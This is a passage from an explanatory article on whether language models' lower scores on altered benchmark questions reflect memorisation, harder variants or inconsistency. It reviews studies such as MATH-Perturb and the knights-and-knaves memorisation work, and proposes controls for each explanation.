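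*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their altered questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy again dropped sharply. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the details added to each question were irrelevant, and approved only 117 of the questions. On those, the models lost at most 2 points, which is within the range of chance. The article concludes that the models had reasonably assumed the added details mattered.

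This explanation is plausible for some questions, but the check is partly circular. A detail that misleads one language model may also lead another to label it ambiguous, so the filter could remove the questions that expose a weakness. One rejected detail gave an item's price "last month", and most people would ignore that price when working out today's cost. Having people judge the details would avoid this problem.

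### Edits that change the method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two new versions of each of 279 difficult problems from MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. The original solution method still works on the simple version but not on the hard one. Both versions have new answers but stay close to the original wording. Some of the problems come from MATH's training set, which developers may train models on, and others from its test set, which they are supposed to leave out of training.

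The last two columns of the table show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the original and simple versions for each group of problems.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Change on training problems | Change on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | −0.6 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | −4.9 | +3.5 |
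| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | −7.9 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | −9.8 | +1.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% | −25.0 | +2.6 |

If the simple versions were just harder, accuracy should have fallen on both groups. MetaMath's accuracy fell by 25 points on the training problems and rose slightly on the test problems, which is strong evidence that it had relied on recall. The size of the effect is roughly

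effect of recall = drop on training problems − drop on test problems

The method estimates recall at 27.6 points for MetaMath but only 3.2 for o1-mini. With 164 training problems and 115 test problems, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, and GPT-4 Turbo showed the opposite pattern. The method also underestimates recall if a developer trained on the test problems by accident.

Hard edits lowered every model's score, but they are designed to make the problems harder. O1-mini lost about 15 points on the training problems and 17 on the test problems, so its drop is not evidence that it had memorised particular problems. Individual errors are more informative. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting together, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order and the second speaker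 must sit next to both of the others, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this condition as equivalent to sitting together and answered 1/12.

The model was inconsistent even on that example, getting the hard version right in half of 20 attempts. Huang and colleagues attributed 30% of its mistakes to this confusion with the original. From small samples of errors on other problems, they estimated that memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's.

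### Memorised logic puzzles

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated their own puzzles for *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* so that they could control what the models had seen. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". Then Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", the roles are reversed. A model that had memorised the first puzzle could easily get the second one wrong.

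The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, then edited the puzzles. Their measure of memorisation is

memorisation score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the edit) ÷ all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those after the edit, the score is 0.5. The fine-tuned models reached about this level on training puzzles with eight people. Scores were generally lower on puzzles the models had not trained on. The same program generated both sets, so they are well matched and the difference is good evidence of memorisation.

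Yet the models also got better at solving new puzzles, even when the training examples gave answers without reasoning. Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. As Llama 3 8B trained for longer, it memorised more puzzles, but of the training puzzles it solved, it failed a smaller share after they were edited. A model can therefore memorise its training puzzles and learn a general method at the same time, so evidence that it recalled some answers does not show that it can't solve new problems.

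The general method had limits, however. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, accuracy fell almost to zero. They suggest that the models did not apply the new definitions because they associate knights with honesty.

### Familiar wording

A model may also do better on a question it has not memorised because the question's phrases are common in the training data. *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) measured this with two OLMo and two Pythia models, whose training data are public. It scored each test question by how often its seven-token sequences appeared in the training data. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, accuracy differed by up to 20% between questions whose wording favoured the correct answer more and those whose wording favoured it less.

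Replacing nouns and verbs with synonyms, usually rarer ones, reduced accuracy by 16–27.5% of its original level on PIQA and two other tests of meaning and general knowledge, and by 7–16% on grammar tests. OLMo 7B's accuracy on PIQA, for example, fell from 79.2% to 64.6%.

Standard measures of memorisation, including extraction and the neighbour test, did not predict which questions the models would get right. This suggests that the drop had little to do with memorised test questions. It may not be purely an effect of familiarity either, since dictionary synonyms often fit a sentence badly. A small language model rated about 95% of a sample as keeping their meaning, but a sentence can keep its meaning and still be awkward to read. The phrases in questions that models newly got wrong were less common than before, but this was also true of the altered questions in general. A better test would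 check whether familiarity fell more in those questions than in the ones that models still got right.

### Results for the latest models

Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* tested models on closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they had an 86% chance of getting all 16 attempts in a group right.

Some of that difference arises because a model has to succeed 16 times in a row. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only about 61% of the time. The models did much better than this because their errors were concentrated in a few prompts. They had about a 95.5% chance of answering a single prompt correctly all four times. If the four prompts in a group were unrelated, the models would get the whole group right about 83% of the time, close to the actual 86%. Failing one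 prompt therefore made a model only slightly more likely to fail the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it lacked the skill the group tested.

The researchers wrote all the prompts themselves, so the results don't measure recall of published questions. The first prompt in each group was about as hard for the best models as its variants, as one would expect if the models had seen none of them. The wrong answers contained more direct evidence of recall. In about 8% of them, a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with a changed condition. These errors occurred in less than 1% of attempts across all 18 models. Errors in interpreting images accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

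People answered the first prompt in each group correctly 90.8% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test them on the variants or on repeated attempts, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

### Controls for the rival explanations

A lower score on altered questions can mean that the model recalled the originals, that the new versions are harder, or that the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Each explanation implies different results.

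| Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the originals | A larger drop on questions from the training data, and wrong answers that match the original answers | Make the same kinds of edit to similar questions the model has not seen |
| Harder variants | Similar drops on seen and unseen questions | Keep the size of the numbers and the steps similar, and test both versions on people who have not seen either |
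| Inconsistency | Different answers when the same version is repeated | Run both versions several times |

Researchers could best match the seen and unseen questions by writing a new set and putting a random half of it in the training data, as Wei and colleagues did with their planted text.

Inconsistency alone should not lower a model's average score, but it can appear to do so if researchers look only at questions the model first got right. Suppose a model has memorised none of 100 questions and has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly, whether original or edited. It will solve about 80 originals, then about 64 of the edited versions of those 80. This looks like a one-fifth drop and gives a memorisation score of 0.16 on Xie and colleagues' measure. Rerunning the same 80 originals would reveal the mistake, because the model would solve only about 64 of those too.
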